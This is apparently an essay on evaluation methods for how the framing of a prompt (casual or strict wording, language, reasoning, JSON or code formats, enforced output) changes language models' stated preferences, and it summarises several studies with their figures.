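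Some of the differences between Blumer and colleagues' prompts are easy to explain. "Regarding these two names, which one would you put first?" was meant to paraphrase the others, but Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the name that came first alphabetically. With numbers, it chose the lower one, so it evidently treated the question as a request to sort.

The same prompt also shows why consistency is poor evidence of preference. In a separate analysis with every possible pair of numbers, Blumer and colleagues found the ranking that best fitted the model's choices and counted the choices that contradicted it. The "put first" prompt had the least to do with liking anything, yet it produced the most consistent answers. Only 0.2% of its choices contradicted the ranking, compared with a third for "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?"

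Other effects are harder to explain. Prompts phrased as commands, such as "Please indicate which of these two names you lean towards", seemed to shift choices towards the option presented first. Prompts with a qualifying phrase in the middle seemed to shift them towards the second, at least for names and cities. If commands have this effect, a strict frame could increase position bias simply because it is a command. The evidence is weak because only three of the 50 prompts are commands.

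The study is also limited as a test of casual language. Gemini labelled the tone of 18 prompts as formal, 17 as direct, 13 as soft and only two as casual. Those two ask which name "gets your vote" and which one the model would "personally fancy", and both are much less casual than "hey, quick one". All 50 prompts end with an instruction to respond with only the chosen option. The results therefore show how much answers vary within a mostly strict register. They are a suitable baseline for measuring the effect of a change in register, which the study did not test.

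*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* gives little reason to expect any style of wording to be generally more reliable than others. Five models graded dialogues, answers and summaries using five paraphrases of each grading prompt. The measure of agreement was Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Repeated runs of an identical prompt at a temperature near zero scored 0.89. Across paraphrases, kappa fell to 0.24 by the study's headline figure, or 0.40 when averaged over the kinds of grading task. Human annotators who worked from the same paraphrases scored 0.80.

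The paraphrases differed in six recurring ways, including whether they gave the model a role, how they phrased the instruction and how they specified the output. In a permutation test, no feature consistently brought the models' judgements closer together.

This doesn't contradict Blumer and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. A command could push one model towards the first option and another towards the second, which would change both models' answers without making them agree. With 50 grading prompts, the test could also have missed a small effect. Still, an evaluator has no good reason to choose the strict frame in the hope of greater accuracy.

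The grading study also contains a warning about chance. When the identical prompt ran repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7, kappa was only 0.39.

### Longer answers and reasoning

A casual request usually gets a longer reply, but the extra words can influence the choice only if they come before it. In a reply that begins "The sea! You can swim, and...", the explanation comes after the choice and cannot have changed it. When scoring free replies, the evaluator should record whether the choice comes before or after the explanation.

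Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values that models express in short and long answers. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions and a list of the values each action serves. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. Disclosing it serves honesty and courage, while staying silent serves independence and privacy.

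For the short answers, a model only named an action. Nair and Wang estimated the strength of each value with an algorithm designed to rate players in team games, treating the values behind the chosen action as the winning team. For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for the values it ranked highest. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared.

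The two sets of scores correlated only weakly in all five model families, though post-training improved the match a little. Among the long answers, the scores from five arguments matched those from 10 or 20 less well than the scores from 10 and 20 matched each other.

This is suggestive, but the short and long answers differ in more than length. Deciding what Emma should do is a different task from putting arguments in order, so a model might favour disclosure and still begin with privacy to deal with the main objection. The two scoring methods also have little in common, which would lower the correlation even if the model's values were perfectly stable. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and are now old.

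The census gives a cleaner comparison because in both formats it scores the first answer the model commits to. The most common answers mostly stayed the same, but the differences between models were less stable. Parikh ranked the models by how unusual their answers were, and the rankings with and without the one-word instruction correlated at only 0.58. An evaluator testing a single model should therefore check both formats, even where the combined results for all models look the same.

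A one-word instruction removes reasoning from the reply, but many current models can still work through the question beforehand in a separate block of text, which the instruction doesn't cover. The census included 25 models that let users turn this feature off. Parikh measured how conventional their answers were by surprisal, the average of −log₂ q, where q is an answer's estimated share among the answers of all the other models. Each extra bit means the answers are typically half as common.

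Average surprisal was 2.10 bits with reasoning off and 1.54 bits with the models' normal settings, under which 22 of the 25 models gave more conventional answers. The difference of 0.56 bits means that reasoning made the typical answer about 1.5 times as common among other models.

In Wang and Zhang's voting dilemma, by contrast, reasoning may have helped models recover facts that the wording left out. "Name a tree" leaves out no facts, and reasoning about it may only confirm that oak is the expected reply. The holiday question is more like "Name a tree" than the voting dilemma.

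A model's reasoning can also vary with the wording of the prompt. Blumer and colleagues had a second model list the considerations that appeared in the reasoning before each choice, and the most prominent considerations differed between prompts. They caution, citing earlier research, that the reasons a model writes down are not always the basis for its decision.

The evaluator should therefore use the same reasoning setting for the strict and casual frames. If the budget allows, running both frames with reasoning on and off will show whether a difference between them depends on reasoning. The evaluator should also check whether the temperature setting has any effect. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, 47 of the 105 models gave answers that varied as much as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5.

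## French, Chinese and other language versions

Suppose a model picks the sea in 70% of answers to the strict English question and in 55% of answers to the French version (the numbers are invented). The model may treat French as evidence that the user lives in France, and pick what suits someone there. Its answers may also reflect different training text, because people write different things about seaside holidays in French than in English. Or the translation may have changed the options, for example if "la montagne" is more closely associated with skiing than "the mountains" is.

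Extra versions of the question help to separate these explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the gap between the English and French answers:

| Extra test | Clue to location | Different training text | Altered options |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the same location for the user in both languages | Gap closes | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Translate the French version back into English and ask that | Answers match the English version | Answers match the English version | Answers match the French version |
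| Translate the instruction but keep the options in English | Gap mostly remains | Gap may shrink | Gap closes |
| Translate the options but keep the instruction in English | Gap shrinks | Gap may remain | Gap remains |

None of these tests isolates the effect of training text, which is the explanation left when the other two fail. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), a study of how a model's internal activity changes with language, notes that proving training data plays a causal role would require access to the data or experiments that vary it. More than one explanation can also hold at once, in which case the gap will only partly close. Prompts in two languages are unusual, and a model may read one as a translation exercise, so the last two tests are best treated as supporting evidence.

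As with strict and casual frames, the gap between languages also has to be larger than the variation between paraphrases, so the evaluator needs about five independent translations per language.

### What translation does to the options

The French and Chinese versions of the holiday question are close translations, but they differ in politeness. English "you" has no polite form. The French question uses the formal "vous", while the Chinese one uses the everyday "你" instead of the polite "您". Only the Chinese version says "please". A difference between the French and Chinese answers could therefore come from register, so the evaluator should either match the level of politeness or test both forms in each language.

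"Mer" and "montagne" are both feminine, so grammatical gender does not complicate the choice here. It could if the choice were between "la mer" and "le lac" (the lake). A question starting with "lequel", the masculine form of "which one", would match only the lake, and a model that began its answer with "la" would already have chosen the sea.

Connotation is harder to control. "海边" is an ordinary phrase for a seaside holiday, but "山里" can suggest remote countryside more than a resort. Back-translation may not reveal this, since a translator will probably translate "山里" as "in the mountains", which loses the connotation. Native speakers who see only the Chinese version should describe what each option brings to mind.

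A translation can also replace a common word with a rare one. That alone is unlikely to decide a choice, since in Parikh's English census the correlation between a word's frequency and its number of answers averaged only 0.30 within a category. But the census did not test two-option questions or other languages.

Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, used back-translation to choose translations of 600 questions from an English advice forum. They generated 32 translations of each question into 12 languages, including Chinese but not French. They then translated every candidate back into English four times and selected one whose back-translations stayed consistently close to the original. Average similarity ranged from 0.876 for Japanese to 0.976 for Spanish.

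As a further check, they repeated their analysis with only the translations that scored at least 0.95. This kept 463 of the Spanish questions but only 139 of the Japanese ones. Their main comparison, between answering in a language and answering in English as a native speaker of that language, came out in the same direction in all 12 languages, so bad translations are unlikely to explain the result.

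### Language as a clue to location

Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, tested whether a model's medical advice depends on the language of the question. The prompts described a 38-year-old with a two-week headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. Gemini 3.5 Flash had to recommend the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care. Wong repeated the question 30 times in each of six languages.

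The model recommended the emergency room in 30% of answers in English and Arabic, 20% in Chinese, 13% in Spanish, and none in Hindi or Japanese. It rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language, with averages between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10. When Wong had the model translate the Japanese prompt into English before answering, the emergency-room rate was 37%, close to the original English figure, so altered wording in the Japanese prompt is unlikely to explain the difference.

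Adding to the English prompt that the patient was in Tokyo lowered the rate from 30% to 7%, and adding that the patient was in Mumbai lowered it to zero. Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's medical customs.

The results with a stated American location complicate this conclusion. The rates still differed by language: 40% in English, 47% in Japanese, 70% in Spanish, 73% in Hindi, 90% in Arabic and 97% in Chinese. They should have been about the same if language mattered only as a clue to location, but the range across languages grew from 30 points to 57. Perhaps the model treats a Chinese speaker in the United States as a visitor without a regular doctor, but the experiment can't show this. It also covers only one model and one set of symptoms, and independent native speakers did not check the prompts.

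Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, looked for the same kind of inference in questions about law and public services. They wrote 60 short prompts that name no country, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", and a bilingual researcher produced matching English and Chinese versions. Seven models, four American and three Chinese, answered each version under three system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message). One was empty, one asked for a helpful and concise answer, and one required a single best response. An annotator recorded which country's institutions each of the 2,520 answers assumed. A second person relabelled 150 answers and agreed on 83% of them.

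With a single answer required, 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts used a Chinese framework and 74.5% of answers to English prompts used an American one. Most of the remaining Chinese answers described general principles without assuming any country. Pooling the figures for the other two system prompts in the same way gives:

| System prompt | English prompts answered for the US | Chinese prompts answered for China |
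|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 51.0% |
| Helpful and concise | 25.2% | 45.2% |
| Single answer required | 74.5% | 53.3% |

Forcing models to give a single answer hardly changed the results for Chinese prompts but tripled the share of American answers to English prompts. When they weren't forced to choose, models asked in English often compared several countries or stayed general. An evaluator who saw only the forced answers would conclude that models assume a particular country more strongly in English than in Chinese, while the unforced answers suggest the opposite.

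In all seven models and under all three system prompts, Chinese prompts produced more Chinese frameworks than English prompts did, and English prompts produced more American ones. The developer's country doesn't explain this pattern. When forced to give one answer to an English prompt, the Chinese models assumed American institutions more often than the American models did (81% against 70%). Wang and Suresh don't claim to have isolated the effect of language, since translated wording and hidden instructions from the companies that serve the models could both contribute. Stating a location in both languages would have tested the most obvious explanation, that the models infer the user's location from the language.

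### A test of software recommendations

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, compared English and Chinese requests for advice on programming tools. They work at Amplifying, a company that tracks what coding agents recommend and has a commercial interest in showing software vendors that such tracking matters. In July 2026, they put 60 questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and two models from Beijing, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, in both languages and across five software projects. They ran each model twice on every combination they used and collected 1,860 responses in total. All requests came from American IP addresses, so the models could not have inferred from the connection that the user was in China.

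About 1% of Kimi's answers in English recommended a vendor that mainly serves China, compared with 32.5% of its answers in Chinese. The share rose from 2.7% to 49.3% for GLM and from 1% to 23.9% for Claude. Chinese answers also named more tools on average, 2.1 compared with 1.5 in English, which gave them more chances to include a Chinese one.

The change in the top recommendation is a better measure because Ong and Vikati also report how often it changed between two identical runs:

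| Model | Changed between identical runs | Changed between English and Chinese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.7% | 30.4% | 9.7 points |
| Kimi K3 | 29.6% | 47.2% | 17.6 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.9% | 60.9% | 26.0 points |

About two thirds of Claude's 30% is the variation to expect from asking the same question again. Without the first column, a reader might attribute all of it to language.

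The reasons given in the answers suggest that the models infer the user's location from the language of the question. In Chinese, GLM recommended the Chinese service Amap for maps and explained that developers can't use Google Maps directly inside China. Kimi and GLM gave separate advice for users inside and outside China in nearly 60% of Chinese answers, compared with under 5% of English ones. Recommendations changed most for text messaging, where foreign services may not work in China. For search software, no model recommended a Chinese vendor in either language.

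When asked which language model to build an app with, Kimi most often recommended Claude in English (57%) and DeepSeek in Chinese (80%). Its reason for recommending DeepSeek was that developers in China can easily reach it and pay for it. Someone who tested Kimi in only one language might report that it prefers an American competitor, or the reverse, depending on the language. Both results are compatible with a single aim of recommending a service that the user can use.

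Each model ran inside its own company's coding program, with hidden instructions, so differences between models may come from the programs. The comparison between languages is more reliable because the program stayed the same. Ong and Vikati wrote the Chinese prompts themselves, without native speakers, and results for single categories rest on 10 to 30 answers per model and language. When an answer recommends one tool for China and another for everywhere else, the top recommendation may depend on which market the answer covers first. The study again lacks a control that states the location. A Chinese prompt for an app with users in Chicago, and an English one for an app with users in Shanghai, would show how much of the change between languages remains when the location is stated.

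### When a changed answer is reasonable

When the best answer depends on the user's location and the user hasn't stated it, a model can reasonably use language as evidence of location. The strength of that evidence depends on the language. Most people who write in Simplified Chinese live in mainland China, while French speakers are spread across France, Belgium, Switzerland, Quebec and much of Africa. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of a chatbot's Chinese-language users live in mainland China and 50% of its French-language users live in France. Assuming Chinese tax law would then be wrong for one in ten of the Chinese-language users, and assuming French tax law would be wrong for half of the French-language users.

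Some mistakes also do more harm than others. A developer who gets the wrong map service loses an afternoon, but Wong points out that a Hindi-speaking immigrant in San Francisco could ask about symptoms that need urgent care and get advice meant for India. For questions like this, Wong recommends that the model ask where the user is, and Wang and Suresh recommend that it either ask or say which country its answer applies to. A forced choice usually prevents the model from asking about the user's location or stating which country it has assumed.

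A model can reasonably answer "Which holiday should I take?" differently in French, since the user may live near the Alps. But the user's location has no bearing on "Which do you prefer?", which asks about the model's own preference, so it doesn't justify a different answer. If stating the user's location in the prompt makes the answers to the second question match across languages, the model was probably choosing for the user, and the evaluator has not yet measured the model's own preference.

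### Different training text

Some differences between languages have no plausible connection to the user's location. Parikh gave models the prompt "Pick a word" in 44 languages and found that the default answer varied by language. "Serendipity" was the default only in English. The most common answer meant "sky" in Persian, Malay and seven Indic languages, "sun" in Spanish, Russian and Ukrainian, "peace" in Arabic, Hebrew and Amharic, and "cat" in Japanese and Polish.

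Models probably favor cats in Polish, peace in Arabic and "sun" in Spanish because they learned different habits from text in each language, rather than because their preferences change with the language. "Sun" has no practical advantage for a Spanish speaker, and the prompt offers no options for a translator to alter. Habit alone might therefore lead a model to choose "sun" over "moon" in Spanish.

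In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 39 survey-style questions about each of the leaders of 197 countries, such as whether the model approved of the leader's handling of the economy. They asked the questions in English and Mandarin, and native speakers reviewed the machine-translated prompts. Models answered on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to scores from −1 to 1. The models generally favoured democratic leaders, but they rated authoritarian leaders significantly more favourably in Mandarin than in English.

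Most of these leaders don't govern Chinese speakers, so practical advice for a user in China can't explain the result. A model might still tailor its answers to what such a user would probably like to hear. Repeating the Mandarin questions with a stated location outside China would test this. Models may also generally give more favourable answers in Chinese. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the scores of democratic and authoritarian leaders, which stays the same if every leader's score rises by the same amount.

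Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, found signs of both a general shift in stance and one specific to the topic. They had four models write letters, reports, stories and other texts about 60 political issues, using manually translated prompts. On issues concerning China, the share of entirely favourable texts rose from 11% in English to 30% in Chinese for DeepSeek-V3, and from 7% to 17% for Llama 3.3. On issues concerning the United States, DeepSeek's share of entirely favourable texts also rose, from 6% to 11%, but its share of mostly or entirely critical texts rose from 19% to 30%. On average, changing the language altered the distribution of stances slightly more than switching between American and Chinese models did. These were open writing tasks, so the figures don't show how often a forced choice would change.

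Won and Hu's study helps separate the effect of language from the effect of a stated identity. Eight models read an interpersonal problem and chose whether to confront the other person, withdraw, or try a less direct approach such as mediation. In English, they chose confrontation 34.1% of the time. In the 12 other languages, this fell to 28.8%. When the question was in English but the models were told to answer as a native speaker of one of those languages, it fell only to 32.3%. The instruction reproduced about a third of the drop, so most of the drop depends on something other than knowing the speaker's native language. The test doesn't rule out that the models guessed where the user lived, since the instruction described only the person answering.

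*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared models' answers with those of Chinese and American people. On a questionnaire about moral values, prompting in a country's language moved answers towards those of its people more readily when the model also came from that country. A guess about the user's location wouldn't by itself explain this difference. Training data or developers' decisions in post-training could cause it.

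In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), models scored almost the same for cultural sensitivity in local languages (47.48%) as in English (47.54%), but the results varied by country. Models scored 0.9 to 6.3 points higher in the local language for France, Germany and Spain, and 1.3 to 4.2 points higher in English for India, Japan, Korea and Türkiye. The paper suggests that English had the advantage for the second group because much of the detailed commentary on non-European societies is in English. This explanation is tentative because the comparison covers only seven countries and the differences are small.

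The language of a prompt can also change a model's ratings without much changing how it ranks the options. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) had models rate people from 34 regions for warmth and competence in Chinese and English. GLM-5.2's ratings were lower in English by an average of 0.47 for warmth and 0.74 for competence, but the order of the regions stayed similar, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.83. Every other model's correlations were at least 0.75. A shift that affects all the ratings equally would not change a forced choice between two regions, so rating tests can overstate how much preferences depend on language.

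### Which questions change with language

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, tested whether a multilingual model is a "polyglot" that gives the same answer to a question in every language, or a "multitude" that behaves like a collection of single-language models with different values.

Labat and colleagues took their questions from the European Values Study, a survey of people across Europe. Human translators had already produced the national questionnaires, so the team did not need machine translation. They matched up 142 questions across Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, and released the set as the Multilingual European Value Survey. For the experiment they used the 24 questions with five-point answer scales, most of which ran from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly".

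Each question appeared in eight languages, with its five answers in all 120 possible orders, letters or numbers as labels, and three different endings to the prompt, for a total of 5,760 prompts per question. The model's answer was the label it gave the highest probability. More than 30 open-weight models, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, answered ten of the questions. Only seven gave their most common answer more than 40% of the time on average, and these seven then answered the other 14 questions.

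Labat and colleagues measured consistency as the share of prompts that received the most common answer, which would average 20% if the model chose at random. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 59%, or 77% after they merged the scale into agree, neutral and disagree. They also used entropy, which is 0 bits if the answer never changes and 1.58 bits if the three merged answers are equally common.

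Neither measure shows whether language causes the inconsistency. For that, Labat and colleagues used mutual information, the amount by which knowing the language L reduces uncertainty about the response R:

I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L),

where H(R) is the entropy of all the answers and H(R | L) is the average entropy within a language. Suppose a model always agrees in four languages and always disagrees in the other four. The overall entropy is 1 bit, the entropy within each language is 0, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the model instead agrees with half the prompts in every language, the overall entropy is still 1 bit but the mutual information is 0. The first model fits the multitude hypothesis, and the second is just inconsistent.

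Neither hypothesis held across all questions. Language had the largest effect on answers about whether people need a job to develop their talents, at 0.56 bits on average. The next largest effects were on whether adult children have a duty to care for sick parents (0.43), whether work should come before spare time (0.39) and whether having children is a duty to society (0.38). Qwen2.5 72B's most common answer to the question about jobs and talents was "agree" in three languages, neutral in four and "disagree" in one.

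All seven models disagreed, in all eight languages, with the statement that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Six of the seven agreed in every language that they would give up income to prevent pollution and that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. Labat and colleagues suggest that post-training makes answers more uniform on subjects such as discrimination and the environment, which developers often cover in their rules about harm.

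The results show only how many languages produced each answer, so the French answer is clear only where the answer was the same in all eight languages, as on men's right to jobs. On the question about jobs and talents, Qwen agreed in three languages, but it is unclear whether French was one of them.

Mutual information is low on the stable questions mostly because the answers varied little. Language accounted for about 38% of the total entropy on men's right to jobs (an average of 0.12 of 0.32 bits) and a similar share, about 43%, on jobs and talents (0.56 of 1.31 bits). Language was about as informative as the order of the answers, at 0.19 to 0.35 bits per model compared with 0.21 to 0.26 for order.

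Even professionally translated questions don't always have the same meaning. One question in the English questionnaire is whether employers should favor "British people" over immigrants, while the other questionnaires name their own countries' people. Four more of the 24 questions are about groups such as the elderly "in Great Britain". A model's answers could therefore differ because the questions name different countries, such as Britain and Russia. The study also used only one wording per language, so it can't separate the effect of a language from the effect of one translator's phrasing.

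*Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a small informal test of models newer than the study's 2024 ones, also found that the effect depends on the topic. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two smaller models scored topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech were fairly stable across four languages, but scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion were generally lower in Arabic. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality relatively high scores in Chinese, which an evaluator probably wouldn't have predicted if they expected answers in each language to match its country's official attitudes.

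## The question disguised as code or structured data

A code frame can be a function with a missing return value, like `preferred_holiday()`. It can also be a blank in a configuration file, where programs keep the values they use when nobody has chosen otherwise:

```yaml
# allowed values: sea, mountains
default_holiday: ____
```

Or the evaluator can leave the question in English and change only the form of the reply:

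> Which do you prefer, a holiday by the sea or a holiday in the mountains? Reply with JSON only, in the form {"holiday": "<sea or mountains>"}.

JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange labelled data. A valid reply here would be `{"holiday": "sea"}`, where `holiday` is the field name and "sea" is its value.

These versions differ in more than appearance:

| Form | Apparent task | Who is choosing | Text it resembles | Room for hedging |
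|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing return value | Finish a program | Unclear | Source code | A comment, or code that asks the user |
| Configuration default | Pick a setting for people who haven't picked one | A developer, for users | Settings files | A comment |
| JSON field | Answer a question | The model | Messages between programs | None, unless another field allows it |

Only the JSON version is clearly the same question as the strict frame. A developer who hates the beach might still set `default_holiday` to "sea" because most customers like it, so even a perfect completion of that line would not reveal the model's preference. The function could be read as either a question about preference or a choice of default.

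How much a model can hedge in JSON depends on the fields. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) uses several JSON formats for the same kind of survey question. One has only an answer field, another has an argument field followed by an answer field, and a third has a probability for each option. The argument can influence the answer only if it comes first, as in a free reply. The German instructions ask for the "most probable" answer option. That wording suits a prediction of how people would respond, but an evaluator who copied it into a preference test would be asking for a prediction rather than a preference.

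### Two readings of a coded answer

In December 2022, The Intercept reported that the newly released ChatGPT had written programs that scored travellers' security risk by nationality, sometimes after first refusing.

One explanation for such cases is that post-training teaches a model to give acceptable answers in conversation, which hides a tendency that still appears in code. The other is that a model asked for code writes what a typical program of that kind would contain, much as it says "oak" when asked for a tree.

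Both readings predict that answers in chat and code will differ, so finding a difference doesn't help to choose between them. Other comparisons are more useful:

| Comparison | Hidden tendency | Typical program |
|---|---|---|
| Change the program's purpose but keep the options | Answer stays the same | Answer follows the purpose |
| Use several code and data formats | Answer stays the same | Answer can vary with the format |
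| Test many models | Models can keep their differences | Models converge on conventional answers |

If a model changes its answer when asked to reason first, the change is hard to interpret. Reasoning may have corrected an answer given without thought, or it may have made the model respond as it would in polite conversation.

### The census in JSON

Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, reran the earlier version of the one-word census with a different answer instruction. The 31 prompts and 44 models stayed the same, and each model again answered each prompt four times. But prompts such as "Name a tree" now ended with a request to reply only with JSON containing a single field called "word", though nothing forced the models to comply.

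When the models answered "Pick a word" in JSON instead of chat, the share of "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Across all the prompts, average surprisal fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, so a typical answer became about 1.16 times as common among the other models' answers. Parikh scored JSON answers only against other JSON answers, so the drop shows that the models agreed with each other more in JSON than in chat.

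The JSON format mostly made the models' usual chat answers more common. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, and under 4% of JSON answers were words that no model had given in chat. In the three exceptions, the most common chat answer had a fairly small share. Among insects, the most common answer changed from ant, with 43% in chat, to butterfly, with 60% in JSON. Monopoly replaced chess among board games, and tango replaced salsa among dances.

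Surprisal fell in 31 of the 44 models, but only six changes were large enough to stand out from sampling noise, all of them towards more common answers. DeepSeek V3.2, which had given some of the most unusual answers in chat, dropped from 2.63 to 1.32 bits. Claude Sonnet 5, whose answers were already conventional, dropped by only 0.05 bits.

A model's surprisal can also change because other models' answers have changed. Llama 4 Maverick's surprisal rose by 0.56 bits in JSON, although it changed its own answers less than the median model did. The other models had converged on answers that differed from its own. An evaluator testing one model should therefore compare that model's chat answers directly with its JSON answers.

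Parikh then examined 144 cases in which a model had a stable but unusual default in chat, such as Claude Fable 5's choice of gouda when asked for a cheese. Each model answered 20 more times in each format. The defaults recurred in chat with a median probability of 0.90, but JSON significantly changed the answers in 76 of the 144 cases (53%). These cases were selected for being unusual, so the figure doesn't apply to answers like "oak", which mostly didn't change.

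JSON also created defaults. Fable never named cerulean as a colour in chat but always did in JSON. It named "carpenter" as an occupation 0% of the time in chat and 90% of the time in JSON. Of the answers that a model had given all four times in JSON and never in chat, 81% replicated when Parikh repeated the test.

Neither reading explains cerulean well. A typical data file is more likely to contain "blue", and developers have no obvious reason to train a model to avoid cerulean in conversation. In training, Fable may have picked up a habit that JSON triggers and chat doesn't. An evaluator who used only one format would get the same colour every time and might report that Fable has a favourite colour.

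A model's behaviour in chat also doesn't predict how it will respond to JSON. GPT-5.6 Terra and Fable both chose mango as their fruit in 20 out of 20 chat answers. In JSON, Terra chose apple all 20 times, while Fable chose mango 19 times out of 20.

A more mundane explanation is that a provider could reduce randomness by lowering the temperature whenever a request looks like data. Parikh checked this by dividing the number of different answers a model gave to a prompt by the number of times it answered. The average was 0.42 in chat and 0.39 in JSON. Models repeated themselves only slightly more in JSON, so a general drop in temperature is unlikely to explain the shift.

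### Comparing JSON with other formats

Parikh repeated the test with four more formats to find out whether any structured reply has this effect. XML puts the answer between tags, as in `<word>oak</word>`. YAML writes it after a label, as in `word: oak`. CSV, a plain-text table, needs a header row and a row of data. The last format was just a pair of square brackets around the answer.

| Reply format | Change in surprisal (bits) | Share of "serendipity" |
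|---|---|---|
| Plain word | – | 41% |
| JSON | −0.22 | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 | 59% |
| YAML | −0.09 | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09 | 52% |
| Square brackets | +0.13 | 41% |

The changes for JSON, XML and brackets were statistically significant, while those for YAML and CSV were not. JSON also differed significantly from YAML in a direct comparison.

Parikh suggests that training models to use tools explains most of this pattern. When a chatbot searches the web or runs a calculation, it writes a structured request for another program to carry out. Models learn to write these requests in JSON and XML, while they mostly encounter YAML and CSV as material to read. Training that rewards a model for putting the expected value in a field might also make it choose the expected tree.

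That can't be the whole explanation, because "serendipity" became more common in all four data formats, and most of all in YAML. Parikh suggests that pre-training contributes too, since data files in the training text may already favour standard values. The evidence for both explanations is indirect. Each format had only one wording, so some of the differences could come from the phrasing of the instruction, and the study did not include tool calls. A more direct test would compare an open model's JSON answers before and after it was trained to use tools.

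The widening effect of square brackets is harder to explain. Parikh speculates that they look like a fill-in-the-blank exercise and invite a more playful answer.

The comparison is evidence against the idea that structured data reveals a hidden tendency. If it did, JSON and YAML should reveal the same one. If tool-use training causes much of the effect, the JSON answer is as much a product of post-training as the chat answer.

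Two older models, Granite and MythoMax, produced valid CSV only about 1% of the time. Scoring their invalid replies as if they were valid made Granite's answers look 1.49 bits more unusual than in chat. The table therefore includes only models that used the requested format at least 90% of the time. Evaluators should report this percentage for every code frame, because a model that can't write the format may appear to have different preferences.

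### When rules settle the answer

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, found almost no difference between JSON and free text, but they studied a very different kind of choice. Eight models decided on loans, grade appeals and emergency room priority under explicit rules. In one case, the rule required a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant had 672. Some versions added an emotional story about hardship and others added a neutral passage of similar length, both of which were irrelevant under the rules.

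The models normally replied in JSON. Chun and Elkins reran the cases with free-text replies to check whether the JSON format had kept emotion from affecting the decisions. The emotional story changed the approval rate by −0.5 percentage points in JSON and −0.8 in free text. They report the gap between these effects as 0.2 points, after rounding.

This result leaves open whether JSON changed decisions overall. If JSON had raised approvals by ten points for emotional and neutral applicants alike, the gap would still have been about zero. The two effects also have margins of error of about 3.5 points each, so the gap is uncertain by roughly five points. The free-text prompt also asked models to explain their reasoning, so two things changed at once and their effects could have cancelled out.

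Even so, it would be surprising if the format had mattered much here, because 672 is below 680 in any format. The choice between oak and beech has no such correct answer, so frames may matter most for choices that neither facts nor rules determine. The JSON census fits this idea, since the most common answer changed only in categories where it had been weak.

Chun and Elkins also tried three borderline cases. The models always approved a loan applicant who only just met every threshold, with or without the story. But when a student's appeal depended on whether work that was 40% complete counted as "substantial progress", the emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points on average, and by 50 points in Llama 3 8B. The average increase could be due to chance (95% interval −1.5 to 17.9), and Chun and Elkins treat it as a hypothesis for further testing. This result concerns a story rather than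 a format, but it points in the same direction.

Arithmetic explains part of the pattern. Suppose a code frame doubles the odds that a model picks the sea. A share of 0.50 then rises to 0.67, but a share of 0.98 rises only to 0.99, which an evaluator would be unlikely to notice in a hundred answers. This is another reason to include close choices in a test.

### Requesting a format and enforcing it

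A model can ignore the instruction "Reply with JSON only", but many systems can also enforce a format. At each step, the software that runs the model sets the probability of any token that would break the format to zero and rescales the other probabilities. If the format allows only "sea" and "mountains" as values, the model cannot give any other value.

Software that permits only the listed answers can turn a refusal into an apparent preference. For example, a model might start its reply with "It depends" or a refusal 90% of the time, with "mountains" 6% of the time and with "sea" 4% of the time. If the software permits only "mountains" and "sea", the model will choose mountains in 60% of answers. If the evaluator had asked for one of the two words without enforcing it, the replies would have shown that the model rarely chooses either.

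In the census, enforcing JSON output lowered surprisal only slightly more than requesting it did. Across the 36 models on which Parikh could test enforcement, average surprisal was 1.79 bits in chat, 1.56 when the prompt requested JSON, and 1.53 when the software also enforced it. But the enforced format presumably left the choice of word open, because the models had to be able to name any tree, so this result is weak evidence about a format that permits only two values.

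Enforcement had a much larger effect on one of the models in Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of measurements on open models. Verma gave three models 200 school mathematics problems and recorded how many they solved:

| Model | Free reply | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

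Requesting JSON helped two of the models and slightly hurt the third. Enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points compared with requesting it, although Verma describes the middle figure as noisy. Every problem had a single right answer, so format can affect a model's performance even on questions with a definite answer.

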